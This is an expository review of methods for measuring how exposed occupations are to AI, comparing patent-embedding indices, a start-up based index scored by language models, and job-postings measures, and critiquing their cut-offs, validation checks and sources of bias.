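Septiandri and colleagues use each task's highest similarity to any patent because an average would include thousands of irrelevant patents. But one odd patent is then enough to make a task count as matched. They also weight all tasks equally, whereas Webb gave more weight to frequent and important ones.

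With a cutoff at the 90th percentile, about a tenth of all tasks, some 1,788, count as affected however good or bad the matches are. Septiandri and colleagues rejected the 95th percentile because it would have left 55% of occupations with no affected tasks. That is a practical reason, since an index can't rank occupations that all score zero, but it doesn't show that the extra matches at the 90th percentile are correct.

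Two of the authors also judged whether the patent was relevant to the task in 100 random pairs, and they agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so a high value shows that the judges applied the same standard. It doesn't show how many of the patents they judged relevant, because they could also agree that a patent was irrelevant.

Cardiovascular technologists have the highest share of tasks affected, at 16 of 25 (0.64), followed by sound engineering technicians (0.57), nuclear medicine technologists (0.53) and air traffic controllers (0.52). Pile driver and dredge operators are unsurprisingly at the bottom, but insurance underwriters, brokerage clerks and proofreaders are also among the lowest twenty.

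### Why the ranking differs from Webb's

Both methods give high scores to jobs that involve monitoring equipment or interpreting measurements, such as power dispatcher and medical technician, and show more exposure in skilled work than in most manual work. Their results differ for some office jobs. Brookings, using Webb's method, put management analysts among the most affected workers. When Septiandri and colleagues repeated their own calculation with patents from 2010 to 2022, management analysts were among the twenty lowest-scoring occupations.

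The likely reason is that the methods compare different amounts of text. Webb's method links management analysts to AI patents through general pairs such as (analyze, data). Comparing the whole task with the whole abstract favors patents about the same subject, and few AI patents are about reorganizing a client's office. Webb's score also rises with the number of patents that share a pair, but that number doesn't matter under the closest-patent rule. The two studies also used different sets of AI patents and weighted tasks differently, so it isn't possible to say how much of the disagreement comes from embeddings alone.

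Septiandri and colleagues present the elevator installer as a case that embeddings get right. Webb's method ranked the job among the most exposed, but Webb acknowledged that this came from a false match. AI Impact counts only one of the job's 20 tasks, locating malfunctions in brakes, motors and control systems. This is reassuring only because people already believe that AI has little to do with installing elevators.

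The examples of matches that Webb missed are less convincing. Webb's method gave a score of zero to the precision agriculture technician's task of maintaining records. AI Impact matches this task closely to a patent for predicting soil and plant conditions from sensor data. Both texts are about precision agriculture, but predicting the state of a field is a different activity from keeping records. AI Impact also matches the technician's task of installing and maintaining sensors to a patent for checking satellite location data against other sensors, which doesn't involve installation. Embeddings are good at recognizing that two texts share a subject but less reliable at recognizing that they describe the same activity, and an exposure index needs both.

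The bottom of the ranking is a more serious problem for using patents as an early warning. Paralegals and telemarketers are also among the twenty lowest-ranked occupations in the 2010–2022 version, yet telemarketers came first when Felten and colleagues scored occupations for exposure to language modeling. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so these patents should have pointed to it. But only 917 of the patents in the main set contain the keyword "natural language processing", compared with 10,904 for "machine learning". Septiandri and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not capture large language models. The method may have matched the patents correctly and still missed the advance because inventors had patented little of it.

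### Summaries and reconstructed job descriptions

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, wanted to apply the method to almost two centuries of technology, but the text describing both patents and job tasks was poor. Old patents survive as scanned pages, and the quality of the extracted text varies. Liu and colleagues therefore had a language model write a short description of the main innovation in each US patent from 1836 to 2024, and embedded the descriptions with an OpenAI model. Unlike Webb and Septiandri, they included every kind of technology.

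Job descriptions were a bigger problem, because the earliest Dictionary of Occupational Titles dates from 1939. Liu and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with web search to list the tasks of each census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, in the style of O\*NET. This produced 84,393 entries, about fourteen per occupation in each decade.

Liu and colleagues checked the generated task lists against official descriptions for 1940, 1980 and 2010. For each occupation, they averaged the embeddings of the generated tasks and those of the official tasks, then calculated the similarity between the two averages. As a placebo, they also compared each generated list with the official description of a randomly chosen other occupation. The correct pairs were much more similar than the random ones. The 2010 lists were so close to O\*NET's that the researchers suspect the model found O\*NET in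 its search.

The check can't cover 1850 to 1930, the decades for which the generated lists are most needed, and a model that draws on modern web pages may describe an 1880s job with tasks that became typical later. Comparing averages also only shows that a list is about the right occupation. Individual tasks could be wrong without changing the average much, and part of the method depends on individual tasks.

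Liu and colleagues use three formulas. They take the patents issued in the ten or twenty years after the start of a decade and calculate:

exposure of a task = number of those patents whose similarity to the task exceeds the cut-off ÷ number of those patents

mean exposure of an occupation = sum of its tasks' exposures ÷ number of its tasks

concentration = sum over its tasks of (exposure of the task − mean exposure)² ÷ number of its tasks

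In the clinic example, the tasks' exposures are 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the mean is 0.25. The concentration is (0.25² + 0² + 0.25²) ÷ 3, or about 0.042. A job whose three tasks each had an exposure of 0.25 would have the same mean but a concentration of zero.

How exposure is spread across tasks matters because a worker can shift time from one task to another. Software that handles an economist's expense reports leaves more time for research, but the automatic telephone exchange took over nearly everything an operator did. The theory behind the formulas therefore predicts that, at the same mean exposure, demand for workers holds up better when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. Liu and colleagues tested this prediction against census data on employment. An index like Septiandri's, which reports only a share of tasks, can't distinguish broad but moderate exposure from intense exposure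 in one task.

Like Septiandri and colleagues, Liu and colleagues set the cut-off at the 95th percentile, but they rank all pairs of patents and tasks instead of ranking tasks by their single best match. They count the top 5% of pairs as matches, so if a period had 500,000 patents, the average task would match about 25,000 of them. Most of those patents can't describe a way of doing the task, so a match means only that a patent is more closely related to the task than most patents are. Liu and colleagues report nearly identical results with the 90th and 99th percentiles.

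They set the cut-off separately for each decade because language changes over time, using patents from twenty years before the decade's start to twenty years after it. The share of matches is roughly fixed in advance, as with Septiandri's index, so the scores, like Webb's, can't show how much innovation there is.

### Choosing the text, the model and the cut-off

Each study embedded a different part of the patent. Kogan and colleagues used the nouns and verbs of the full text, Septiandri and colleagues used the title and abstract, and Liu and colleagues used a generated summary. Septiandri and colleagues also split 100 abstracts into 356 sentences to compare tasks with single sentences. For 99 of the 100 tasks, the whole abstract was more similar to the task than its most similar sentence was, so they concluded that whole abstracts match better. But higher similarity doesn't necessarily mean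 a more accurate match, and a whole abstract also contains more incidental detail that can resemble an unrelated job.

In one published example, a patent abstract about planning radiotherapy mentions the treatment plans of past patients. It matches radiation therapists, as it should, but also mental health counselors, who write a very different kind of treatment plan.

| Occupation and task | Closest AI patent | Similarity |
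|---|---|---|
| Tool operators: change machine programs | Recording changes to a network's configuration in a blockchain ledger | 0.837 |
| Radiation therapists: give prescribed doses of radiation | Planning radiotherapy | 0.833 |
| Industrial truck operators: drive trucks | Autonomous truck unloading for mining and construction | 0.830 |
| Detectives: sketch crime scenes | Turning photographs into line drawings | 0.820 |
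| Mental health counselors: develop treatment plans | Planning radiotherapy | 0.808 |

A stricter cut-off would remove the counselors, but no cut-off could drop the blockchain patent and keep the one on autonomous trucks. The blockchain patent has a higher similarity, even though it has nothing to do with machine tools and the autonomous-truck patent is clearly relevant to driving trucks. Some of Liu and colleagues' examples are also poor matches. For instance, they link a patent for the spindle of a cotton-picking machine to textile weavers, although the machine did the work of farm laborers.

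Studies that describe the same cut-off can report different numbers of matches. *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025) follows Septiandri's method and divides the matched tasks by whether the closest patent is disruptive, meaning that it breaks with earlier technology, or consolidates existing technology. It reports 397 tasks matched to disruptive patents, 536 matched to consolidating ones and 17,548 unaffected. The affected tasks make up 5% of the total, whereas a 90th-percentile cut-off across tasks should produce 10%.

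The choice of embedding model also matters. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) compares 22 models on patent texts. In one set of results, Qwen3-8B scores highest, with an average of 0.775, while MiniLM-L6, a small, older model that researchers often use for its speed, averages 0.699. The benchmark tests how well models retrieve and sort patents, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they match patents to jobs.

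Different models can still agree on the general field. Seegmiller and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both looked at a 1999 patent for allocating money among financial accounts. Word embeddings linked it most closely to financial managers, credit analysts and loan clerks, while OpenAI's model linked it to financial officers, accountants and auditors. Part of the difference comes from the studies' different lists of occupations. Both results are sensible, but an accountant's score would depend on which study calculated it.

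The choice of country had a modest effect overall. Adding 153,854 patents from China, Japan and South Korea produced scores that had a correlation of 0.93 with Septiandri's originals. But dredge operators, who ranked second from the bottom with US patents alone, joined the occupations that AI might affect, mainly because of Chinese patents. The score for a single occupation can therefore change substantially even when the correlation across hundreds of occupations is high.

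Some researchers also score occupations against other patents, which can show how much of an AI score comes from the technical vocabulary of a job description. *Exposure of Occupations to Technologies of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Meindl, Frank and Mendonça, 2021) calculates separate scores for newer digital technologies and traditional ones. The RAND report *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Force* (Sousa and Sytsma, 2023) distinguishes exposure to AI from exposure to technology in general.

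### Replacing a worker or helping one

Comparing meanings is no better than comparing words at separating inventions that replace workers from those that help them. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an early calculating machine matches the accountant's task of preparing financial statements. The machine did the sums, but accountants still had to decide what to add up, and the machine may have made them more useful. The similarity would be the same if the machine had done the whole job.

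Another of their examples is the refrigerator, which matches people who traded in ice. It harmed the ice trade because customers no longer needed ice, so the match identifies the right workers even though the machine performed none of their tasks.

Septiandri and colleagues tried to measure the two effects separately, using an approach developed by the economist David Autor and colleagues. They treated a match between a patent and a task as potential automation. To measure potential augmentation, in which technology makes workers more productive or creates demand for new expertise, they compared patents with the detailed job titles in a census index, which includes new specialties as they emerge. By this measure, AI is more likely to help hearing aid specialists than to replace them.

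But the same patent can count on both sides. For example, a patent for creating digital maps matches both the job title "digital cartographer" and the task of mapping forest land with digital systems. Similarity to a job title shows that an invention is related to a specialty, but concluding that it creates work for specialists requires a further assumption. Septiandri and colleagues describe 45% of truck and tractor operators' tasks as having "been automated", but their evidence shows only that those tasks resemble patents.

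Kogan and colleagues similarly concluded that their own measure seemed to combine inventions that save labor with inventions that require skills existing workers lack. In a later paper, *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), they measured exposure to labor-saving and labor-augmenting technologies separately. With exposure to labor-augmenting technologies, earnings rose for newcomers to the affected jobs but fell for workers already in them. So even an index that perfectly distinguished the two kinds of technology wouldn't show which workers gain.

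### Start-ups in place of patents

Patents miss much of AI because companies often don't patent software, and the patents they do file take time to appear in databases. In *Follow the money*, Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2026) used start-ups instead of patents. They reasoned that investors fund a product only if they expect someone to buy it, so funded start-ups should indicate where companies are trying to sell AI.

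Fenoaltea and colleagues collected descriptions of 958 AI start-ups backed between 2005 and March 2024 by Y Combinator, a US firm that funds and advises young companies. They paired each one with O\*NET's short descriptions of 1,016 occupations, which gives about 973,000 pairs. For each pair, they asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta that anyone can download, whether the start-up's product could help directly replace humans in some of the job's tasks. The model had to answer yes or no from the two descriptions alone. This method uses no embeddings, cosine similarity or cut-off.

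score of an occupation = number of start-ups with a "yes" ÷ number of start-ups

General office clerks score highest, followed by other information-heavy occupations such as data scientists and market research analysts. Athletes, judges and pediatric surgeons score low. Database administrators and lawyers have almost identical AIOE scores because they rely on similar mental abilities, but on the start-up index, which runs from 0 to 1, database administrators score about 0.8 and lawyers about 0.05.

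Fenoaltea and colleagues think start-ups avoid work where mistakes are costly or where people want a human to take responsibility. They point out that, among occupations with high AIOE scores, critical thinking is a crucial skill in about 65% of those that start-ups mostly ignore and about 25% of those they target most. This fits their explanation, but there is another possible explanation in how their own score is calculated. It counts how many start-ups could affect a job, so a general tool for handling documents raises the score of every office job, while a product for lawyers raises only theirs. If 40 of the 958 companies worked only on legal software, together they would add only 0.04 to the score for lawyers. The low score may mean that law is a specialized market rather than one that investors avoid.

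Errors also matter more for low-scoring occupations. Fenoaltea and colleagues checked a sample of the answers by hand and found Llama 3 right 95% of the time. If it made mistakes equally often in both directions, an occupation that no start-up served would still score about 0.05 before any rescaling, the same score as lawyers. Differences among these occupations may therefore be mostly noise, though the gap between lawyers and database administrators is far too large to be noise.

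The question also asks about replacement, which similarity can't measure, but the answer is yes if even one task can be replaced. Fenoaltea and colleagues say that the index measures start-ups' interest in an occupation, not how much labor their products would save. In a 2024 preprint, they tried a stricter question, whether the product was designed to replace humans in the job. Under that question, a company that makes self-driving cars might no longer count for school bus drivers if its description doesn't mention buses. The stricter question hardly changed the ranking of occupations.

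The results also held up when GPT-4o replaced Llama 3, and when 830 European companies replaced the Y Combinator ones. These checks make it less likely that the ranking depends on one model or one investor's taste. Both models could still share a bias about which jobs AI suits, despite instructions to rely only on the descriptions. The data also leave out products that large technology companies develop themselves.

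Other studies use embeddings to compare job tasks with texts other than patents. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) compares O\*NET tasks with descriptions of "skills" collected from the software platform GitHub. Skills are instruction files that tell an AI agent how to do a particular kind of work. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) scores each task in public-sector job advertisements by its similarity to the closest of 680 tasks for which people already use Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

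The public-sector study also had language models rate the same tasks directly. The correlation between these ratings and similarity was 0.284 for individual tasks and 0.386 for whole job advertisements. Tasks in the top tenth for similarity had ratings 44% higher than those in the bottom tenth, but similarity accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ratings of individual tasks.

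## Building an index from job postings

Employers have to describe the work they want done when they hire, so job postings can pick up changes that O\*NET's slowly updated descriptions miss. Researchers turn postings into several quite different measures but tend to call all of them "job postings data". The share of postings that mention AI can rise in the same year that postings for jobs exposed to AI fall. These results are compatible because the first measures how often employers mention AI, and the second measures how many workers they are seeking for exposed jobs.

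| Measure | What goes in | What researchers compute | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-skill share | The skills in each posting and a list of AI skills | Share of postings with at least one AI skill | Demand for people who build or use AI |
| Task demand | Skills or duties in postings, sometimes with data on how firms use AI | How much employers ask for each task | How jobs change at firms that adopt AI |
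| Postings in exposed occupations | Number of postings per occupation and a separate exposure score | Gap between more and less exposed occupations | Whether hiring moves away from work that AI can do |
| AI developers' postings | Advertisements from companies that build AI | Number of research vacancies, alone or relative to published papers | Where developers are expanding research |

### The share of postings that ask for an AI skill

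The AI-skill share comes from Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass, a company that gathers postings from job boards and company websites and sells the data. Its software extracts the skills from each posting and compares them with a list of AI skills. One match is enough for a posting to count, as Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) explains:

AI-skill share = number of postings that list at least one AI skill ÷ number of all postings

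The list covers AI ethics and governance as well as technical skills, so a posting for a machine-learning engineer and one for a lawyer who knows AI regulation count equally.

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the figures in its annual review of AI. According to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI skills appeared in 2.6% of US postings in 2025, compared with 4.7% in Singapore, the highest share, and 1.9% in the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 170,881 AI postings in California, or 17.18% of the national total, which implies about 995,000 nationwide. AI postings made up 13.2% of all postings in the information sector, up from 7.8% a year earlier, and 1.3% in transportation and warehousing.

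Postings match mostly on general terms. Skills in the "artificial intelligence" cluster appear in 1.70% of US postings and those in the "machine learning" cluster in 0.99%, but neural networks appear in only 0.20% and visual image recognition in 0.09%. These percentages overlap because one posting can list skills from several clusters. Python, a programming language that AI developers use heavily, is the most common specialized skill in AI postings, but only about a quarter of them ask for it. Many of the remaining postings are probably for people who will use or manage AI rather than build it.

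Lightcast revises its list every year. For the 2026 report it added 24 skills and a tenth cluster for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The company puts the list at more than 300 skills in its account of that report, over 350 in Magrini's *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* (2025), and more than 400 in Magrini's *Emerging skills in AI jobs*.

Adding terms to the list of AI skills can raise the share of postings counted as asking for them, even if employers' requirements don't change. Suppose that in each of two years, 20 of 1,000 postings ask for machine learning and another 6 ask for experience with AI agents but no other AI skill. If the list includes machine learning in both years but agents only in the second, the share rises from 2% to 2.6%.

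| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Postings that ask for machine learning | 20 | 20 |
| Postings that ask only for AI agents | 6 | 6 |
| Share with the list in use that year | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Share with the new list in both years | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Comparing the headline figures from each year's report would show growth of 30%. Recalculating the first year's figure with the new skill list removes this false rise. Stanford HAI also gives 2024 figures for the agent skills, so its comparison of those skills uses the same list for both years.

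The 2026 revision can't have distorted the US share by much. Agent skills appeared in 0.23% of US postings in 2025, so even if none of those postings listed another AI skill, the new cluster would account for only 0.23 of the 2.6 percentage points. But small revisions add up over a decade, and recalculating old years doesn't fully solve the problem, because a list from 2026 will miss AI jobs from 2012 that employers described in words they no longer use.

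Shares within a cluster need similar care. Lightcast reports that ChatGPT, chatbots and conversational AI all declined as skills between 2024 and 2025. In Stanford HAI's counts, though, postings that mention ChatGPT rose from 5,535 to 14,376. ChatGPT's share of the postings with agent skills fell from 25% to 16% because the number of those postings roughly quadrupled. Over the same year, mentions of "agentic AI" rose from 151 to 16,541. Some of that increase must reflect new work, but the term was also new, and the counts don't show how many employers renamed a job they would have advertised anyway.

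Other researchers count firms instead of postings. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research group of the job site Indeed, found that the share of firms with at least one posting that mentions AI rose from about 2% in 2018 to almost 6% by the end of 2025. Among the 1% of firms with the most postings, half had at least one that mentioned AI, partly because a firm with more postings has more chances to mention it.

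*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) found a similar 5.5% for 2025 in Lightcast's data. Liu and Webber, of the Federal Reserve Board, treat such postings as a sign that a firm has adopted AI. In a Census Bureau survey, about 10% of businesses said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Liu and Webber conclude that postings identify unusually intensive use, because many workers use AI even though their job descriptions don't mention it.

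### Changes in the tasks employers ask for

Most patent-text indices take an occupation's tasks from one edition of O\*NET and keep them fixed. With job postings, researchers can study whether employers' demand for a task falls once AI can help with it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) did this for publicly traded US companies, using about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million postings.

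Hampole and colleagues used employees' profiles to find out what each company does with AI. Many AI applications combine standard algorithms with a company's own data and are unlikely to qualify for a patent, but the employees who build them have good reason to describe them on their resumes. The researchers searched the job descriptions in the profiles for AI terms, then had the language model Llama 3.1 extract each use of AI as a short phrase. For example, from a JPMorgan employee's description of working on risk models, it extracted "Forecast risk and fraud in various lending businesses, including auto, card, and home lending". In total, the model extracted more than a million phrases from about 500,000 positions.

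Hampole and colleagues then compared embeddings of these phrases with embeddings of O\*NET tasks, counting the most similar 5% of pairs as matches. From the matches they calculated how exposed each task is at each firm in each year:

exposure of a task at a firm = (number of the firm's AI applications that match the task ÷ number of the firm's AI applications) × log(1 + number of the firm's AI applications)

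Suppose a bank has 40 AI applications and 6 of them match the task of reviewing loan documents. The task's exposure is 6/40 × log(41), or about 0.56. If the bank later has 80 applications and 12 match, the fraction stays the same but the exposure rises to 0.66. Unlike Webb's scores, Hampole's reflect both how much AI there is and what it is used for, which is necessary for tracking change over time.

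Postings come in at the next step. Software from Lightcast identified the skills in each posting, about 17 on average, and Hampole and colleagues used embeddings to link each O\*NET task to the 1% of skills closest to it. They measured a firm's demand for a task as the share of all the skills in its postings for an occupation that relate to that task, over a five-year window. Then they calculated how much this share changed over the following five years:

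change in demand = (new share − old share) ÷ average of the two shares

Dividing by the average gives nearly the same result as an ordinary percentage change when the change is small, but it also works when one of the shares is zero.

A task whose exposure was one standard deviation higher lost about 2% of its demand over five years. If 5% of the skills in a bank's postings for analysts related to fraud modeling, that share would fall to about 4.9%. The effect is small. Hampole and colleagues compared tasks within the same occupation, firm and year and allowed for the economy-wide trend in each task, so a hiring freeze or a general decline in fraud modeling can't explain the result. Employers could still have stopped listing a skill because they took it for granted or contracted the work out. The links between tasks and skills are also loose, with roughly 300 skills attached to a typical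 task.

To see whether jobs shrank as well, Hampole and colleagues calculated the mean and concentration of each occupation's exposure at each firm, much as Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues did with patents, but gave important tasks more weight. Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so the researchers looked at the universities where each firm had traditionally recruited. If those universities later produced many AI graduates, adopting AI became cheaper for the firm, regardless of its own prospects. Using this variation, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in mean exposure cut an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. A similar rise in concentration increased that share by about 7.5%, as the theory predicts when workers can move to tasks that AI doesn't affect.

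The net effect on the economy was modest because firms that adopted AI also grew. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost nearly 2% of their share of employment over five years. Food preparation workers' share also fell, although AI did little of their work, because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly. Hampole and colleagues attribute about 14% of the variation in the growth of occupations' employment shares to AI.

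Their measure of AI adoption agrees well with other evidence. Across groups of similarly sized firms in the same sector, it had a correlation of 0.9 with adoption in the Census Bureau's survey. After adjustment for firm size and similar factors, its correlation was 0.67 with the number of AI postings and 0.36 with AI patenting. The weaker link with patents fits the argument that much applied AI is never patented. The data end in 2023, and the method only finds AI that a firm's own staff develop. A firm that buys chatbot subscriptions for everyone may have no employee whose resume mentions AI, so the method would probably work less well for years after 2023.

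Researchers can also take the tasks from the advertisements themselves. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hauser and colleagues extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service vacancies published between 2018 and 2026. Eight language models then estimated how much of each task current AI systems could do. Differences among tasks within the same role accounted for 65.3% of the variation in the scores, while profession and grade together explained only 4.0%. Two posts with the same title can therefore differ considerably in exposure, which a single score for the occupation hides. Because the scores are judgements by models, they have the same weaknesses as other judgement-based indices.

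### The number of postings in exposed occupations

Some economists count the postings in each occupation rather than analyze their text. They take a score of each occupation's exposure to AI from another source, then check whether postings fell more in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

In September 2026, Dodini and Smith, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, did this for Texas in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*. They use an exposure score developed by the AI company Anthropic, which links O\*NET tasks to what people do with its chatbot Claude. They interpret the score as the share of an occupation's tasks that generative AI can automate. It is nearly 5% for medical records technicians. Software developers, web designers, managers, clerical workers and editors are among the most exposed.

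They combined these scores with Lightcast's quarterly counts of postings and compared occupations within the same industry, so that a slump in one industry, such as technology, would not look like an effect of AI. By the end of 2023, postings for occupations with 10 percentage points more automatable tasks had fallen 5% relative to less exposed ones, and by early 2025 the gap was about 8%. At that gap, if postings for a less exposed job fell from 1,000 to 900, postings for a job in the same industry with 10 points more exposure would fall from 1,000 to about 828.

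Ten points is a large difference on this scale. Dodini and Smith report that more exposed firms shifted their postings toward less automatable work by 2 percentage points, nearly half the average, which implies an average of only about 4%. This low average helps explain why the estimated effect on all Texas postings is much smaller, at 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

The decline could have come from new companies that need fewer people or from old ones closing. To check, Dodini and Smith followed firms that had postings throughout the period. The more exposed of these firms cut their postings 5–6% by mid-2024 and 8–9% by early 2026, about as much as the overall decline. Estimates for the whole United States were also similar.

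Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied postings in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published in May on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog. Using Lightcast data and an AI exposure score from Anthropic, they compared occupations scoring at least 0.2 out of 1 with the rest. Postings for the exposed occupations fell relative to the others, but the fall began before ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. If AI were gradually displacing workers, the gap should have opened after the release and kept widening. The economists also found no difference between junior and senior postings in exposed occupations, even though studies of employment have found larger declines among young workers.

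The studies may disagree partly because they made different comparisons. The New York economists compared occupations across the whole economy, so a slump in technology hiring that began in 2022 could have lowered postings for exposed occupations even if AI had no effect. The Dallas study guards against that by comparing occupations within industries. But the New York finding about timing is still a serious problem for explaining the gap by AI, because a chatbot can't have reduced hiring before it existed. Dodini and Smith report how postings changed after the release but don't discuss whether the gap was already widening before it.

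UK Civil Service data suggest a delay between ChatGPT's release and a fall in postings for jobs more exposed to AI. Ledingham, Hauser and colleagues grouped jobs by department, profession and grade, and measured each group's exposure from postings that predate ChatGPT. In the first year after the release, exposure made little difference to the number of postings. In the second year, groups one standard deviation more exposed had 10.4% fewer postings. Departments may need time to change their hiring, but the researchers did not observe AI adoption and can't establish that it caused the decline.

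Liu and Webber found that firms and industries that adopted AI did not post fewer jobs overall between September 2023 and November 2025. If the statistical link between a firm's AI postings and its later postings were entirely causal, AI would have raised postings by only 0.04% to 0.13% in 2025. Their findings are compatible with the Dallas result, since a company can advertise fewer clerical jobs and more jobs of other kinds.

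This kind of index keeps exposure scores fixed while the postings change. If a new AI system could handle much of legal drafting, the index would not move until law firms changed their hiring, and even then the effect would be hard to see if lawyers had started with a low score.

### Vacancies at the companies that build AI

AI developers don't publish everything they know about their research, but they still have to hire. *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* (Page and Heston, 2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore uses job postings as well as publications to study research at Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. For each year from 2013 to 2019, it counts the companies' AI publications, identified by a classifier trained on papers from a preprint site, and their postings for researchers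 that listed machine learning as a skill.

Publications stayed roughly constant while postings rose more than sevenfold, so publications per posting fell steadily. Page and Heston suggested that less of the companies' research was suitable for publication, each paper took more work, or the companies were choosing to publish less. The data don't show which explanation is right, though only the last would mean that outsiders were seeing a shrinking share of the research.

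The comparison works only if postings track research activity. Page and Heston checked this against LinkedIn and found that, among the 20 companies with the most such postings, those with more postings also had more researchers with machine-learning skills. The number of these researchers at the five companies grew by 27% between June 2019 and June 2020. But the 20-company result compares companies at one time, so it doesn't establish that a rise in one company's postings means a similar rise in its research. A company may post more openings because people keep leaving. Employers were also becoming more likely to write "machine learning" in an advertisement, so some of the sevenfold rise may come from new wording for the same kind of job.

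CSET later built a broader dataset of AI publications, patents and workers at hundreds of companies, described in its Emerging Technology Observatory's *Private-Sector AI Indicators*. The workforce figures come from public LinkedIn profiles rather than postings. An "AI worker" is someone in a data science or technical research role who has a relevant degree if the role requires one. This definition is stricter than Lightcast's one-skill rule, but the data depend on what people write about themselves, and LinkedIn is blocked in China and Russia.

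The dataset is also of limited use for tracking changes over time. It has yearly counts for publications and patents but only a single total for workers, which ETO last updated in late 2024. ETO archived the dataset on May 11, 2026, so it is no longer updated for the companies whose hiring is of most interest now.

Job postings could reveal what a company plans to build as well as how many people it wants to hire. If a chatbot company starts looking for engineers who work on robot hands, that is a clue to its plans well before a product exists. But companies know that competitors read their postings, and can keep the wording vague or recruit people directly. Research can also expand without any new vacancies if a company buys more computing power or uses AI to do more of the work.

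### Why demand is easier to measure than capability

Demand for a skill is a weak measure of how well the technology works. An employer may look for people to build AI agents because agents have become useful, or because they are unreliable and need a lot of engineering. The AI-skill share rises in both cases. It could even fall as AI improves. Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, points out that some employers may consider AI skills too common to mention, and few advertisements for office jobs ask for experience with e-mail.

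Hampole's measure comes closest to measuring what AI can do. If an employee's resume lists an AI application, a company paid to develop it for a particular purpose, which suggests that AI could do at least part of the job. The method also links the application to a task, a firm and a year. However, resumes don't give error rates, and people rarely list projects that failed. This evidence of capability also comes from the resumes, while the job postings provide evidence of demand. The Civil Service scores are designed to measure capability, but they are untested estimates by language models of what AI can do.

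Job postings from AI developers measure capability less directly, but they could give an earlier signal because companies hire researchers before those researchers produce results. Hiring more researchers increases effort, which may not lead to a better system. The count of postings in occupations exposed to AI gives a later signal. By the time hiring falls, employers have usually had months or years to try the technology, and many other economic changes could also have reduced hiring.

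### Missing vacancies and unreliable text

Online postings never cover all hiring. Dodini and Smith note that farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services are underrepresented in Lightcast's data. Firms that retrain their staff to use AI may not advertise jobs at all. In the New York Fed's region, significantly more firms report retraining workers in jobs exposed to AI than reducing hiring. Liu and Webber note that the mix of jobs advertised online changes over the years, which makes it difficult to compare postings over long periods.

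The number of websites that Lightcast searches may also have changed. Liu and Webber, citing a page from 2018, put it at more than 65,000, while Dodini and Smith put it at more than 220,000. If the difference reflects wider coverage, the number of postings would have risen even if hiring had stayed constant. A share of postings is less sensitive to this, as long as the added websites carry a similar mix of jobs.

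One posting can also advertise many jobs. Only 4% of the Civil Service vacancies were for ten or more people, but they accounted for almost half of the jobs on offer. A department that replaced one national campaign with fifty local advertisements would seem to have increased its hiring fiftyfold.

Some employers post jobs they don't intend to fill, perhaps to collect resumes for later or to look as if they are growing. If these postings make up a steady share of the total in every occupation, they raise the counts but have little effect on trends or comparisons. But if they became more common in occupations exposed to AI, they could hide a fall in demand for workers. Comparing postings with payroll records would help detect this.

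Buzzwords affect the AI-skill share most directly. Magrini acknowledges that some employers use AI buzzwords without a clear meaning, and under Lightcast's rule a single one is enough to classify an ordinary vacancy as an AI job. Counting how many AI skills a posting lists, or checking whether they appear among its main duties, would make the measure less sensitive to buzzwords, but it would also miss employers who want only one specific AI skill.

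Employers who draft their advertisements with a language model could unintentionally cause a similar problem. If, as a simplification, every skill in a posting had an independent 0.15% chance of being on the AI list, about 2.5% of postings with 17 skills would count as AI jobs. If the model padded each posting to 25 skills, the share would rise to 3.7%, even if employers' needs had not changed.

Model-written text could also distort the measures that extract tasks. A language model asked to write an advertisement for a policy adviser may list the typical duties of the role and leave out whatever makes this post different. The variation that Ledingham, Hauser and colleagues found among jobs with the same title would then shrink in the postings even if the jobs stayed as varied. And when another language model scores the text for exposure, it may be judging a description that no one at the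 employer wrote.

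## Turning a single score into a series over time

Most patent-text indices rank occupations for one period, as Septiandri's does for 2015 to 2022. Repeating the calculation every year would be an unreliable way to track progress, because many of the published scores would hardly change on average, however fast AI improved. They could also change for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, such as a court ruling or a new edition of O\*NET.

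### Direction and intensity

A relative-frequency score like Webb's measures the direction of innovation, which is the mix of tasks that inventors work on, but not its intensity, which is how much they invent. Suppose inventors file 10,000 AI patents in one year, and 100 of them match the task of reading X-rays. Ten years later they file 50,000, and 500 match. The task scores 1% in both years, although the number of matching patents has grown fivefold.

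A percentile cut-off like that of Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues has a similar effect, since it keeps the average exposure of a task near 5% regardless of how active inventors were. The average can drift slightly because the patents used to set a decade's cut-off include earlier ones that the score leaves out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture the intensity of technological progress, and they advise caution in interpreting its slow changes over time.

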